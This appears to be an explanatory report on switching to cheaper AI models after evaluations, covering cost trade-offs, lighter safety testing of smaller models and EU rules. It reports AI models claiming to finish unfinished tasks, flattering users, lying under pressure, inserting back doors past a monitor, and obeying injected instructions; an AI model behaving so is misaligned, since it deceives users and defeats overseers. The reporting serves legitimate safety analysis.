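# When a passed evaluation is enough to deploy a faster, cheaper AI model

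## What does it mean to replace a model on the strength of evaluations?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of data to produce text and, increasingly, to operate software. Most organisations that use one send requests to a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI rather than running the model themselves. They pay by the token, a fragment of text that averages a little less than an English word. Each developer sells several models and releases new ones every few months, so customers repeatedly have to decide whether to move work to a cheaper or faster model. In this report, the incumbent is the model now in use, and the candidate is the model that might replace it.

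Nobody can yet predict how a model will behave in a given job by examining its internals, so people test it. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers, and a model passes when its score meets a threshold someone has chosen. Replacing a model on the strength of evaluations means treating that pass as sufficient reason to switch, which it sometimes is. A shop that sorts customer emails into five folders can learn most of what it needs to know by running both models on a few thousand old emails. A company that lets a model operate its servers overnight learns much less from a passed evaluation of the same size.

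### Ways to make a service cheaper

The simplest way to pay less is to pick a smaller model from the same family. A smaller model has fewer parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it does less arithmetic for each token. Anthropic's price list has four current tiers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports the prices of OpenAI's two newest models, and OpenAI's price page lists the smallest, GPT-6 Luna.

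| Developer | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

At both companies, the most expensive model costs eighty times as much as the cheapest. A gap that wide is recent. Haiku 4.5, the previous small Claude model, cost $1 and $5 when it came out in October 2025, ten times the price of its successor, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*. Prices at the top have fallen much less, with Fable 5.2 costing a fifth less than the version before it, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Buyers have also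 pushed for lower prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) described customers who had recently become much more interested in price, as well as competition from cheap Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

The cost of a task depends on more than the listed price per token. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a rate five times higher for prompts over 100,000 tokens, which raises the model's price from a twentieth of Sonnet 5.5's to a quarter. Models also differ in how many tokens they divide the same text into. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that the same long prompt came to about 1.25 times as many tokens on Haiku 5.5 as on Haiku 4.5.

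Anyone who holds a model's parameters can also shrink the model. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs, which it could not have learned to produce as easily from raw data. Quantisation stores the same model's parameters at lower precision. A model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes at four bits, which lets it run on much cheaper hardware. Either method can leave the total test score almost unchanged while changing which questions the model gets right.

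Lowering the reasoning effort keeps the same model but reduces the work it does. Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle at five effort settings. The lowest took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents. The highest took just over five minutes and cost 3.38 cents, about 36 times as much. The bicycle frame came out well at every setting except the lowest. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026), Willison repeated the test with OpenAI's models. Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at the "high" setting and 88.71 cents at "max", while Sol's cost 13.69 cents at "max". Sol, the smaller model, therefore cost more at full effort than Astra did two settings lower.

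These are single drawings, too few to base a budget on, but they show that an evaluation result applies to a model at a particular setting. Anthropic sets Sonnet 5.5 to high effort by default and Haiku 5.5 to medium, so a customer who relies on the default and changes only the model's name in the code also changes the effort level.

Routing keeps both models in service. A sorting program, often a small model itself, sends easy requests to the cheap model and the rest to the expensive one. Developers give fairly uniform advice on how to divide the work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists large-scale document analysis and the classification of customer interactions among the jobs that lower prices make economical. Franzen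 (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, suggested moving routine extraction and summarisation down to Luna. Under routing, the candidate takes over only part of the traffic, so its score on that part is what matters. Routing also introduces a new kind of error, in which a hard request goes to the cheap model because it looked easy.

### Able enough and safe enough

Someone who proposes a switch may be claiming either that the candidate is capable enough for the work or that it is safe enough to use. People often confuse the two claims because both come with a list of passed tests. But a model passes a capability test by completing a task, and it passes a safety test when the test finds no harmful behavior.

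The claim that a model is able enough needs a high score on a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost, as Newsroom America relates. Anthropic offered Haiku 4.5 as a "drop-in replacement" for the larger Sonnet 4, having found that it coded about as well at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. When a test like this goes wrong, the mistake mostly counts against the candidate. A broken test environment, a clumsy prompt or a short time limit lowers the score, and somebody who wants to sell the model goes looking for the cause. (Test questions that leak into the training data are the exception, since they raise it.)

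Developers also test for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a weapon. On these tests, a low score is reassuring. A rule-out evaluation aims to show that a model is clearly below some level of danger. Anthropic (2026) uses two such levels for chemical and biological weapons in its public summaries of system cards, the documents in which a developer reports a model's tests and its reasons for releasing it. A model at the CB-1 threshold could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. The higher CB-2 threshold concerns the development of new ones. Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2.

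In a rule-out evaluation, which is meant to show that a model is not dangerously capable, a broken environment, a clumsy prompt or a short time limit makes a pass more likely because it lowers the score. The developer was hoping for a low score, so nobody has a commercial reason to investigate. Readers of the result therefore need some evidence that the testers tried hard to get a high score. The same observation can also be reassuring about safety and a drawback for a customer. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 struggled with longer, open-ended research tasks, and counts this as a limit on how far the model could stand in for human weapons experts. A pharmaceutical company that needs months of open-ended research done would count it as a reason to keep its current model.

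Propensity evaluations, a third kind of test, measure what a model tends to do among the things it is able to do. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Sonnet 5.5 and had another model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery and claiming to have finished an unfinished task. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight. On MASK, a public test that puts a model under pressure to state something it believes to be false, Sonnet 5.5 resisted less often than Sonnet 5. A customer switching from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 would therefore get a regression, a behaviour that is worse in the candidate than in the incumbent, even though most results improved.

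Some tests measure a mix of ability and propensity, and interpreting their results requires separating the two. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 an ordinary job and checked whether it could also do damage, such as leaving a back door in a computer system, without an automated monitor noticing. With its reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test, against 49% for Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 scored lower partly because it often declined to try, which is propensity. The monitor also caught most of its attempts, which looks more like a lack of skill, and developers work to improve skill in the next model.

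### Who decides

The developer decides whether to release a model and with which safeguards, such as refusal training, input and output filters, and access limits. The customer decides whether to switch to it. The two tend to compare the new model with different models. A developer usually highlights how a new small model compares with the old small one, while a customer who wants to save money may be switching from a large one.

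Prompt injection is a case where this matters a great deal. In this kind of attack someone hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping that a model working on a user's behalf will read them and obey. Anthropic tested its models on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes, giving the attacker up to 15 attempts. The attacker succeeded 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. A customer who upgrades from Haiku 4.5 cuts the risk more than elevenfold. A customer who comes down from Opus 5.5 multiplies it by seven, using the same candidate with the same test result. Where the model operated a computer through its screen, the figure for Haiku 5.5 was 24.4%. (Anthropic ran these tests without the extra protections that it adds in its own products, so they describe the bare model.)

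Customers can run ability tests that suit them better than any benchmark. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Irugalbandara, Mahendra and colleagues, 2023) tested nine small open models, in 29 variants, as replacements for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in a live product feature. It found competitive quality, more consistent performance and costs 5 to 29 times lower. The models are long obsolete, but testing candidates on the feature itself is still a good approach because it measures the work the customer will hand over.

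Few customers can test a model's safety themselves. A retailer cannot find out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, so it relies on the developer's assurance, which applies to the model as released. If the retailer downloads an open-weight model and quantises it, it may be running a version that nobody has tested for anything except the retailer's own task.

Customers also can't always keep their current model. Anthropic promises to keep Haiku 5.5 available only until October 7, 2027. Once a model is retired, its customers have to switch, and they use evaluations to choose a replacement.

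### How good a pass has to be

For a business with only its own money at stake, arithmetic settles how good is good enough. Every task has a running cost, and some share of tasks fail, at a further cost of L per failure. Suppose the candidate saves s per task in running costs and adds d to the probability of failure. The extra failures then cost d × L per task on average, and the switch pays only when

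s > d × L.

At list prices, a task with 6,000 input tokens and 900 output tokens costs 2.1 cents on Sonnet 5.5 and about 0.1 cents on Haiku 5.5, if both models use the same number of tokens. Switching therefore saves about $0.02 per task. If a failure costs $50, say for a refund and the staff time to sort it out, the largest tolerable d is $0.02 ÷ $50, or 0.0004, which is one extra failure in 2,500 tasks.

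A limit of one extra failure in 2,500 tasks is far stricter than benchmark comparisons lead people to expect. A benchmark gap of half a percentage point, which people treat as near-parity, is one task in 200. If the same gap appeared as extra failures in this job, it would be more than twelve times the limit, and the switch would lose money whenever a failure cost more than $4. Confirming that the true difference is below one in 2,500 takes many thousands of test cases.

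The saving also can't exceed what the incumbent costs. Even a free candidate could save only 2.1 cents on this task, which barely changes the limit. Having a person check the outputs would lower L, but the check would cancel the saving unless it cost less than two cents a task.

The formula uses the same cost for every failure, but a new model can change the kind of failure as well as the number. If both models fail on 1% of tasks, d is zero. But if the incumbent's failures cost $1 each because they are obvious, and the candidate's cost $10 each because nobody notices them for a week, switching adds nine cents of losses per task while saving only two.

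The sum does not work for irreversible harm, because it assumes that savings on many tasks can offset the loss on one. No number of two-cent savings can bring back a dead patient or the only copy of a company's records. Setting L very high does not help much. If the harm could be valued at anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, the permitted d is somewhere between one in 50 million and one in 50 billion, and no testing programme could confirm either.

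The calculation also goes wrong when the harm falls on third parties, because whoever does it counts only their own losses. If a failure costs the business $50 and a stranger $4,950, the business still calculates that it can accept one extra failure in 2,500 tasks. Counting everyone's losses lowers that to one in 250,000. Help with weapons is the extreme case, because the developer and the customer share the savings from a cheaper model, while the people the weapon would injure have no part in the transaction. A model that meets Anthropic's CB-1 threshold gets the matching filters regardless of how much it saves on each task.

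## How do AI companies justify lighter testing of smaller models?

Developers test whether a model has reached a threshold such as CB-1, and the most informative tests are slow and expensive. In an uplift trial, researchers give people a task related to making a weapon, let some of them use the model, and measure how much further those people get than the rest. In expert red-teaming, biologists or security specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help out of the model. An automated test needs only a set of tasks and a program to score the answers. For models that don't exceed the capabilities of its best existing models, Anthropic has repeatedly run the automated tests and skipped the other two kinds.

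It justifies this by comparing the new model with a reference model, one that it has already assessed. The argument has four steps:

1. The developer assessed the reference model and found its risk acceptable with certain safeguards in place.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on tests of dangerous capability.
3. The scores reflect how much help each model would be to a real attacker.
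4. Therefore the new model, with the same safeguards, is no riskier than the reference model.

A developer that reaches that conclusion can skip the expensive tests, since it doesn't expect them to change its decision. It can also release the new model with lighter safeguards than its most capable models have. A mistake in the comparison then matters far more, because lighter safeguards are less likely to stop someone from misusing the model.

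### Claude Haiku 4.5

When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a required set of protections. ASL-2, the ordinary level, required a usage policy, refusal training, some automated detection of misuse, a channel for reporting weaknesses, and enough security to stop opportunistic thieves from taking the model's parameters. ASL-3 added real-time filters for weapons-related content in conversations and security against more capable thieves. A model needed ASL-3 protections once it reached roughly what Anthropic now calls CB-1.

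Anthropic had released its two previous models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, under ASL-3. Because Haiku 4.5 belonged to a smaller class, the company set out to show that ASL-2 was sufficient. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 reports only automated tests, with no uplift trials or expert red-teaming. Anthropic also omitted the testing by government partners that it had arranged for earlier models, because it did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model. It used Sonnet 4, which it had released under ASL-2 in May 2025, as the reference model.

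| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench: laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| LAB-Bench: DNA and protein sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| LAB-Bench: cloning scenarios | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| LAB-Bench: reading figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| VCT: virology questions with images | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long-Form Virology Task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long-Form Virology Task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hard software problems solved | 36.6% | 36.7% |
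| Security challenges solved | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

Anthropic had five biology evaluations, counting LAB-Bench as one and including a test of evading DNA screening. It judged Haiku 4.5 clearly below Sonnet 4 on three of them. The first virology task was an exception. Anthropic explained that Haiku 4.5 was not reliably good at sequence design, because it scored 0.87 on that part of Task 1 but only 0.19 on the same part of Task 2.

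That reading is fair, but part of the breakdown is less reassuring. Each task has a sequence part and a protocol part, and the overall scores are very close to the product of the two (0.19 × 0.87 is about 0.17), so a low score on one part makes the overall score low. On the protocol part alone, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.88 and 0.87, slightly above Sonnet 4 both times and above Opus 4.1's 0.85 on Task 1. Multiplying makes sense if the attacker has no help except this model. For an attacker with other help on sequences, Haiku 4.5 would have been about as useful on the protocol part as Opus 4.1, which Anthropic kept under ASL-3.

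The other exception was the screening test, which measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the checks synthesis companies run on their orders. Both models had full marks on three of its five criteria. On the only criterion where every model was far from full marks, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42. Anthropic pointed out that Haiku 4.5 still did not pass it reliably, and considered the biology results sufficient "taken in aggregate". An aggregate can hide that the model with the lighter safeguards was the most capable one available on one step, though some aggregation is unavoidable when each model does better on some tests.

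The results outside biology were simpler. The software problems come from a public coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic used them to check whether a model could do a wide range of two- to eight-hour engineering tasks on its own. Haiku 4.5 was well short of the 50% threshold and almost level with Sonnet 4. On the security challenges it was plainly weaker. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded once in 30 attempts, and such a generous count makes a low score more convincing. (The policy set no formal threshold for cyber ability, so this result could not have forced a stricter standard by itself.)

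Anthropic also tried to get high scores by testing several versions of Haiku 4.5, including "helpful-only" ones that lacked the usual training to refuse. It reported results from the version that scored highest on most of the evaluations. A low score from a helpful-only version is more likely to reflect a lack of ability than a reluctance to answer.

Under ASL-2, safety depends heavily on the model's own refusals. Haiku 4.5 gave harmless responses to 99.38% of harmful requests, which was statistically no different from the 99.72% of its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. The two differed mostly on scientific subjects, including biological and radiological weapons, where Haiku 4.5 occasionally gave high-level information and Haiku 3.5 refused outright. Anthropic judged that the information was not nearly detailed enough to be harmful and said it was working on the problem. Still, these lapses were in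 the area where Haiku 4.5 would be deployed without ASL-3 filters.

### Fewer tests, same filters

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, after rewriting its policy. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of an earlier system card, the policy adopted in February put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk assessments. Anthropic now publishes those assessments in periodic Risk Reports that cover all its models.

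Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 also describes lighter testing. Because the model did not advance the capability frontier, Anthropic ran automated biology tests and left out any that needed human participants. This time, however, it kept the strict safeguards. Sonnet 5 has real-time filters, controls on who can be exempted from them, a bug bounty for finding ways around them, plans for responding quickly to a successful attack, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic considers these safeguards at least as strong as the old ASL-3 protections.

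Suppose an uplift trial had shown that both models helped novices much more than their scores suggested. Anthropic would then have released Haiku 4.5, a dangerous model, without the protections it needed. For Sonnet 5, the trial would only have confirmed what Anthropic already assumed, and the filters would have been on either way. The policy therefore allows Anthropic to analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold when the protections for that threshold are already in place.

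A fault in one of the Sonnet 5 tests illustrates the benefit. On the first long virology task, outside databases limited how often the model could query them, which made three subtasks impossible. Sonnet 5 scored 0.79, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. If the filters had required a score of at least 0.80, a fault in the test environment could have removed them. Anthropic did not consider the difference meaningful and concluded that the protections were warranted. On VCT, Sonnet 5 scored 0.45, about twice the human experts' average of 0.221. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 had also scored above that average, so Haiku 4.5's VCT result was reassuring only in comparison with Sonnet 4's.

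For the more serious thresholds, Anthropic relied on comparisons with other models. It found Sonnet 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on novel weapons and repeated its conclusion about that model. But Sonnet 5 had beaten Opus 4.8 under most conditions on one relevant test, which involved predicting which modified shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. On automating AI research, Anthropic compared Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5, which it had found was not close to replacing its researchers and had not led to a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. It applied both findings to Sonnet 5 without running a new staff survey. That inference looks safer than the one about weapons, because Sonnet 5 scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research, often by a lot. On one task, Sonnet 5 sped up the training of a language model by a factor of 26, compared with 70 for Mythos 5.

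### When the new model scores as high as the old one

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is not a small model, but it cost half as much as Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model on general sale. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Fable 5 for overall capability and the risk of unintended behaviour, and with Mythos 5 for dangerous abilities. As with Sonnet 5, it ran only automated biology tests, saying that the model did not push the frontier.

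The test scores alone did not show that Opus 5 was weaker than the reference model, Mythos 5. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the new model scored 0.59 on VCT to Mythos 5's 0.56, and did modestly better at designing RNA sequences and predicting their properties. Opus 5 also had the highest score yet recorded on the company's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, though its lead was too small to be statistically meaningful.

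Anthropic instead based its conclusion on a small experiment with a long task. It asked the models to plan and run a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000. The goal was to design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice, at different effort settings. One run produced 17 unranked designs after dropping the requirement to avoid binding to the second protein. The other produced no designs and gave no output for its last eight hours. In both runs, Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work.

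This is useful evidence, since developing a new weapon would be more like a long, open-ended project than a two-hour test. But it comes from three runs of a non-final version of Opus 5. A competent person working with the model might also have stopped it getting stuck in checks by telling it to move on. An uplift trial or a red-teaming exercise would have included such a person. Anthropic had ruled those out because Opus 5 did not advance the frontier, and it cited the conclusions of the same biology assessment as evidence of that, so the reasoning is partly circular.

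In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, largely agreed with Anthropic about the model. He thought it was at least as good as Fable 5 for many practical purposes but weaker at the most worrying tasks, partly because Anthropic had avoided training it on them. He may well be right, but the experiment also bears on earlier decisions. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on automated tests but fell far behind it on a long task. If short tests can overstate a model's relative ability that much, they can presumably understate it too, and Anthropic reported no long biology task for Haiku 4.5 that might have shown its ability was understated.

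Anthropic was more cautious about hacking. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, compared with 132 for Mythos 5 and two for Opus 4.8. Although Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5, Anthropic gave it almost the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, relaxing them only to let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Opus 5's hacking ability before release.

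### The small models of autumn 2026

By the time Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it was treating even its smallest new model as capable of helping with known weapons.

| Model | Released | Main comparisons | Biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Sonnet 4 | ASL-2 |
| Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 | Filters for known weapons |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Mythos 5, Fable 5 | Filters for known weapons |
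| Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Opus 5.5, Opus 5 | Same as Opus 5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Opus 5, Opus 5.5 | Same as Opus 5 |

Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 only automated biology tests, as it had with Haiku 4.5. On four tests of help with known weapons, Anthropic found that Haiku 5.5 did about as well as Sonnet 5 or better, though worse than Opus 5. The Haiku line therefore went from being exempt from filters to having them in one generation. Haiku 5.5 was also much more capable in general, scoring 1,620 on a benchmark of office work in Anthropic's launch results, against 735 for Haiku 4.5. A model is called small because of its place in the current price list, and it can be more capable than a model that was considered large a year earlier.

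Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have lighter biological safeguards than Opus 5.5. In addition to filters against known weapons, Opus 5.5 has broader ones that restrict biology research with both harmful and beneficial uses. Anthropic left the broader filters off the two smaller models because it judged them much less able than Opus 5.5 to help develop new weapons. The case is weaker for Sonnet 5.5, which scored close to Opus 5.5 on three tests concerning known weapons and only slightly lower on the general capability index, at 167.93 to 169.12. That gap is small compared with the margin of error of four to five points either way that Anthropic had given for Opus 5 on an earlier version of the index. The lighter treatment of Sonnet 5.5 therefore depends heavily on its trouble with long, open-ended research. Haiku 5.5 had the same trouble and was also well behind on the index. It beat both Opus 5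 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

Putting the broadest filters on every model would avoid some of these judgements, but it would also block a lot of legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic changed its top model, Fable 5, in August 2026 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because so many of the blocks were false alarms. Fable 5 still refused work in virology and toxicology after the change, so a model with lighter filters is more useful to students of those subjects.

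Haiku 5.5 also has lighter cyber safeguards, and in this area it was much less capable than the larger models. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test of multi-stage hacking operations, run with the safeguards off. Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of them and Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, but a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 managed only 3.3%. Anthropic let Haiku 5.5 help with a wider range of defensive work than Sonnet 5.5, while still blocking penetration testing and other techniques that attackers are more likely to want. The gap is so large that the ranking would hold even if the test were quite inaccurate.

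Several of these verdicts depend on one another. Anthropic concluded that Haiku 5.5 could not substitute for the experts needed to develop new weapons partly because more capable models, including Opus 5.5, could not. It judged Opus 5.5 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the two differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to the same verdict on Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, it probably misjudged the others too. However, this approach lets the company concentrate its effort on one model, which gets more scrutiny than the rest. METR, an independent evaluation group, tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic about their ability to automate AI research.

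Reference assessments also go out of date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updated the thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons. The July verdict on Opus 5 therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing as a verdict on Opus 5.5. This is less of a problem for Haiku 5.5, because Anthropic compared it with models from before and after the change.

### One version standing in for another at OpenAI

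OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires suitable safeguards before the release of any model whose dangerous capabilities reach the level it calls High. The April 2025 version applies to new frontier models, and to incremental updates and distilled models when their capabilities increase by an unexpectedly large amount. This sensibly avoids a full assessment of every minor release, but OpenAI can't tell whether an increase is unexpectedly large without measuring it. The rule therefore works only if OpenAI runs at least some quick tests on models it expects to be unremarkable.

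OpenAI's faster line, the Instant models, shows why an exemption shouldn't be permanent. According to the *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card*, this is the first Instant model that OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and it has safeguards to match. Like Haiku, the Instant line came to need stricter treatment that its earlier models had not needed.

OpenAI also uses the results for one version of a model in place of results for another. Its *GPT‑5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model run with more parallel computation before it answers. Because the two versions share a model, this inference is more plausible than one between separately trained models, especially for questions such as what the model refuses to discuss.

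For dangerous abilities, though, OpenAI infers in the wrong direction, from a weaker configuration to a stronger one, while Anthropic tests a strong model and draws conclusions about a weaker one. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one success about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), so a system that can recognise the successful attempt will do far better than the ordinary version. OpenAI's policy is to test Pro separately where it judges that the extra computation could make a material difference to the risks or to the safeguards needed. The arrangement therefore depends on a judgement that OpenAI has to make before it sees Pro's results.

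### What the shortcut saves

Few people are qualified to red-team a model for biological weapons, and an uplift trial needs recruits, supervision and weeks of work. Anthropic released Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within about fourteen weeks, so running every test on every model would have meant delaying releases or doing each test less thoroughly. A test is also worth running only if a plausible result would change what the developer does. An uplift trial on a model far weaker than one already studied is unlikely to produce such a result, so the experts' time would do more good on the most capable model.

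This argument is strong when the smaller model is far less capable than the flagship, or when the strict safeguards stay on anyway. It is much weaker for a cheap model that comes close to the flagship, which is the kind customers most want. Developers try to make the smaller model nearly as good at coding and research. The more they succeed, the less they can assume it is much worse at dangerous tasks that draw on the same skills.

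According to the system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a new analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Because the comparison is with all the analysed models, a small model can be much more capable than its predecessor without triggering the rule. This is partly reasonable, since the more capable models are already on the market. But those models may have stricter safeguards, in which case the new one could be the easiest way for an attacker to get a certain kind of help.

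The word "significantly" could also let capability drift upwards. Suppose a ten-point gain on some scale counts as significant, and each new model adds six points. The first new model needs no new analysis. The second is twelve points above the original, so it needs one, unless a short discussion in the first model's system card counted as a public analysis. If such discussions count, each model is compared only with the one before it, and five releases could add thirty points without triggering the rule. Anthropic limits this drift to a matter of months by regularly publishing full Risk Reports, as it did in February and August 2026.

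Price complicates the comparison too, because a cheaper model lets an attacker try more often. Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much per token as Opus 5.5, so an attacker could make about forty attempts at a hacking challenge with Haiku 5.5 for the price of one with Opus 5.5, if each attempt used the same number of tokens. That is a big assumption. In *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*, thezvi noted that Sonnet 5 used so many tokens on one set of benchmarks that it cost more, despite its lower price per token. If Haiku 5.5 had a 3.3% chance of success on every attempt at every challenge, at least one of forty attempts would succeed 74% of the time, better than the 67.6% Opus 5.5 achieved.

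Real challenges are unlikely to work like that. Haiku 5.5 may solve the same few easy ones every time and never solve the others, in which case forty attempts would be hardly better than one. A completion rate of 3.3% is compatible with either pattern. Anthropic could find out which is closer to the truth by giving Haiku 5.5 forty attempts at each challenge, much as it gave Haiku 4.5 thirty.

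## What do European and American rules accept in place of a full assessment?

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own policies for testing some models lightly, but in the European Union they also answer to a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these duties currently apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

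*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, describes how to carry out the assessment. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. The Code's safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, allows lighter treatment for a "similarly safe or safer model". This provision is the closest thing in law to Anthropic's reference-model argument.

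### The conditions

A company that wants the lighter treatment first needs a safe reference model, which has to meet three conditions:

1. Either the reference model was on the market before the Code came out, or it has been through a full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office.
2. The company knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
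3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. On relevant, up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks, all the new model's scores are lower than the reference model's or equal to them, within a negligible margin of error.
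3. The company knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reason, that would lead it to expect a material increase in risk.

The company may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk, but it must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and anything it doesn't know about the reference model. It compares the models separately for each risk, so a new model could qualify on cyberattack risk but not on biological weapons risk.

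The exception for older models is generous, since a model released in early 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard. For newer models, the rule is stricter than Anthropic's own policy because the reference needs a full assessment, which seems to exclude any model that was itself cleared by the lighter route. A company therefore couldn't add six points of capability with each release and compare each model only with the one before.

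### What a company saves

Signatories normally have to let qualified outsiders evaluate a model before release, but a model that qualifies as similarly safe is exempt. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so the exemption could save a company about a month. The company also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model is among the company's most capable and qualifies on every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office.

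The company still has to do its own assessment of the model. It must make a serious effort in its evaluations to bring out the model's full ability, and it must send the AI Office a report explaining how both models meet the conditions. The exemption mainly spares the company outside scrutiny, whereas Anthropic's shortcut lets Anthropic skip its own expensive tests. The Code allows some of that too, because companies needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. If a company has misjudged the comparison, the exemption removes the outside reviewers who would be most likely to notice the mistake.

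A reference model can lose its status, for example if someone discovers that it helps with weapons far more than its tests suggested. The company then has six months to find another reference model or do everything it skipped for the new model, including the external evaluation. It can keep selling the new model in the meantime, unless it concludes that the new model's risk is unacceptable. Six months is a long time at the current pace of releases, and several models could depend on the same reference.

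### Trying the rule on Haiku 4.5

Anthropic justified its treatment of Haiku 4.5 under its own policy, but we can use the same scores to see how the European rule would apply. Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, so it could be a reference model under the exception for older models. The two models also had the same level of safeguards. Haiku 4.5 scored lower than Sonnet 4 in seven of the nine comparisons in the earlier table, but it had non-negligible leads in the other two, of nine points on reading figures and sixteen points on one of the virology tasks.

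Anthropic would therefore have to argue that these were minor increases with no material effect on risk. Haiku 4.5's much lower score on the other virology task would support this argument, but the model's slight lead on the laboratory-protocol parts would not. The argument is defensible, but it depends on how much other help an attacker has, which the scores don't measure.

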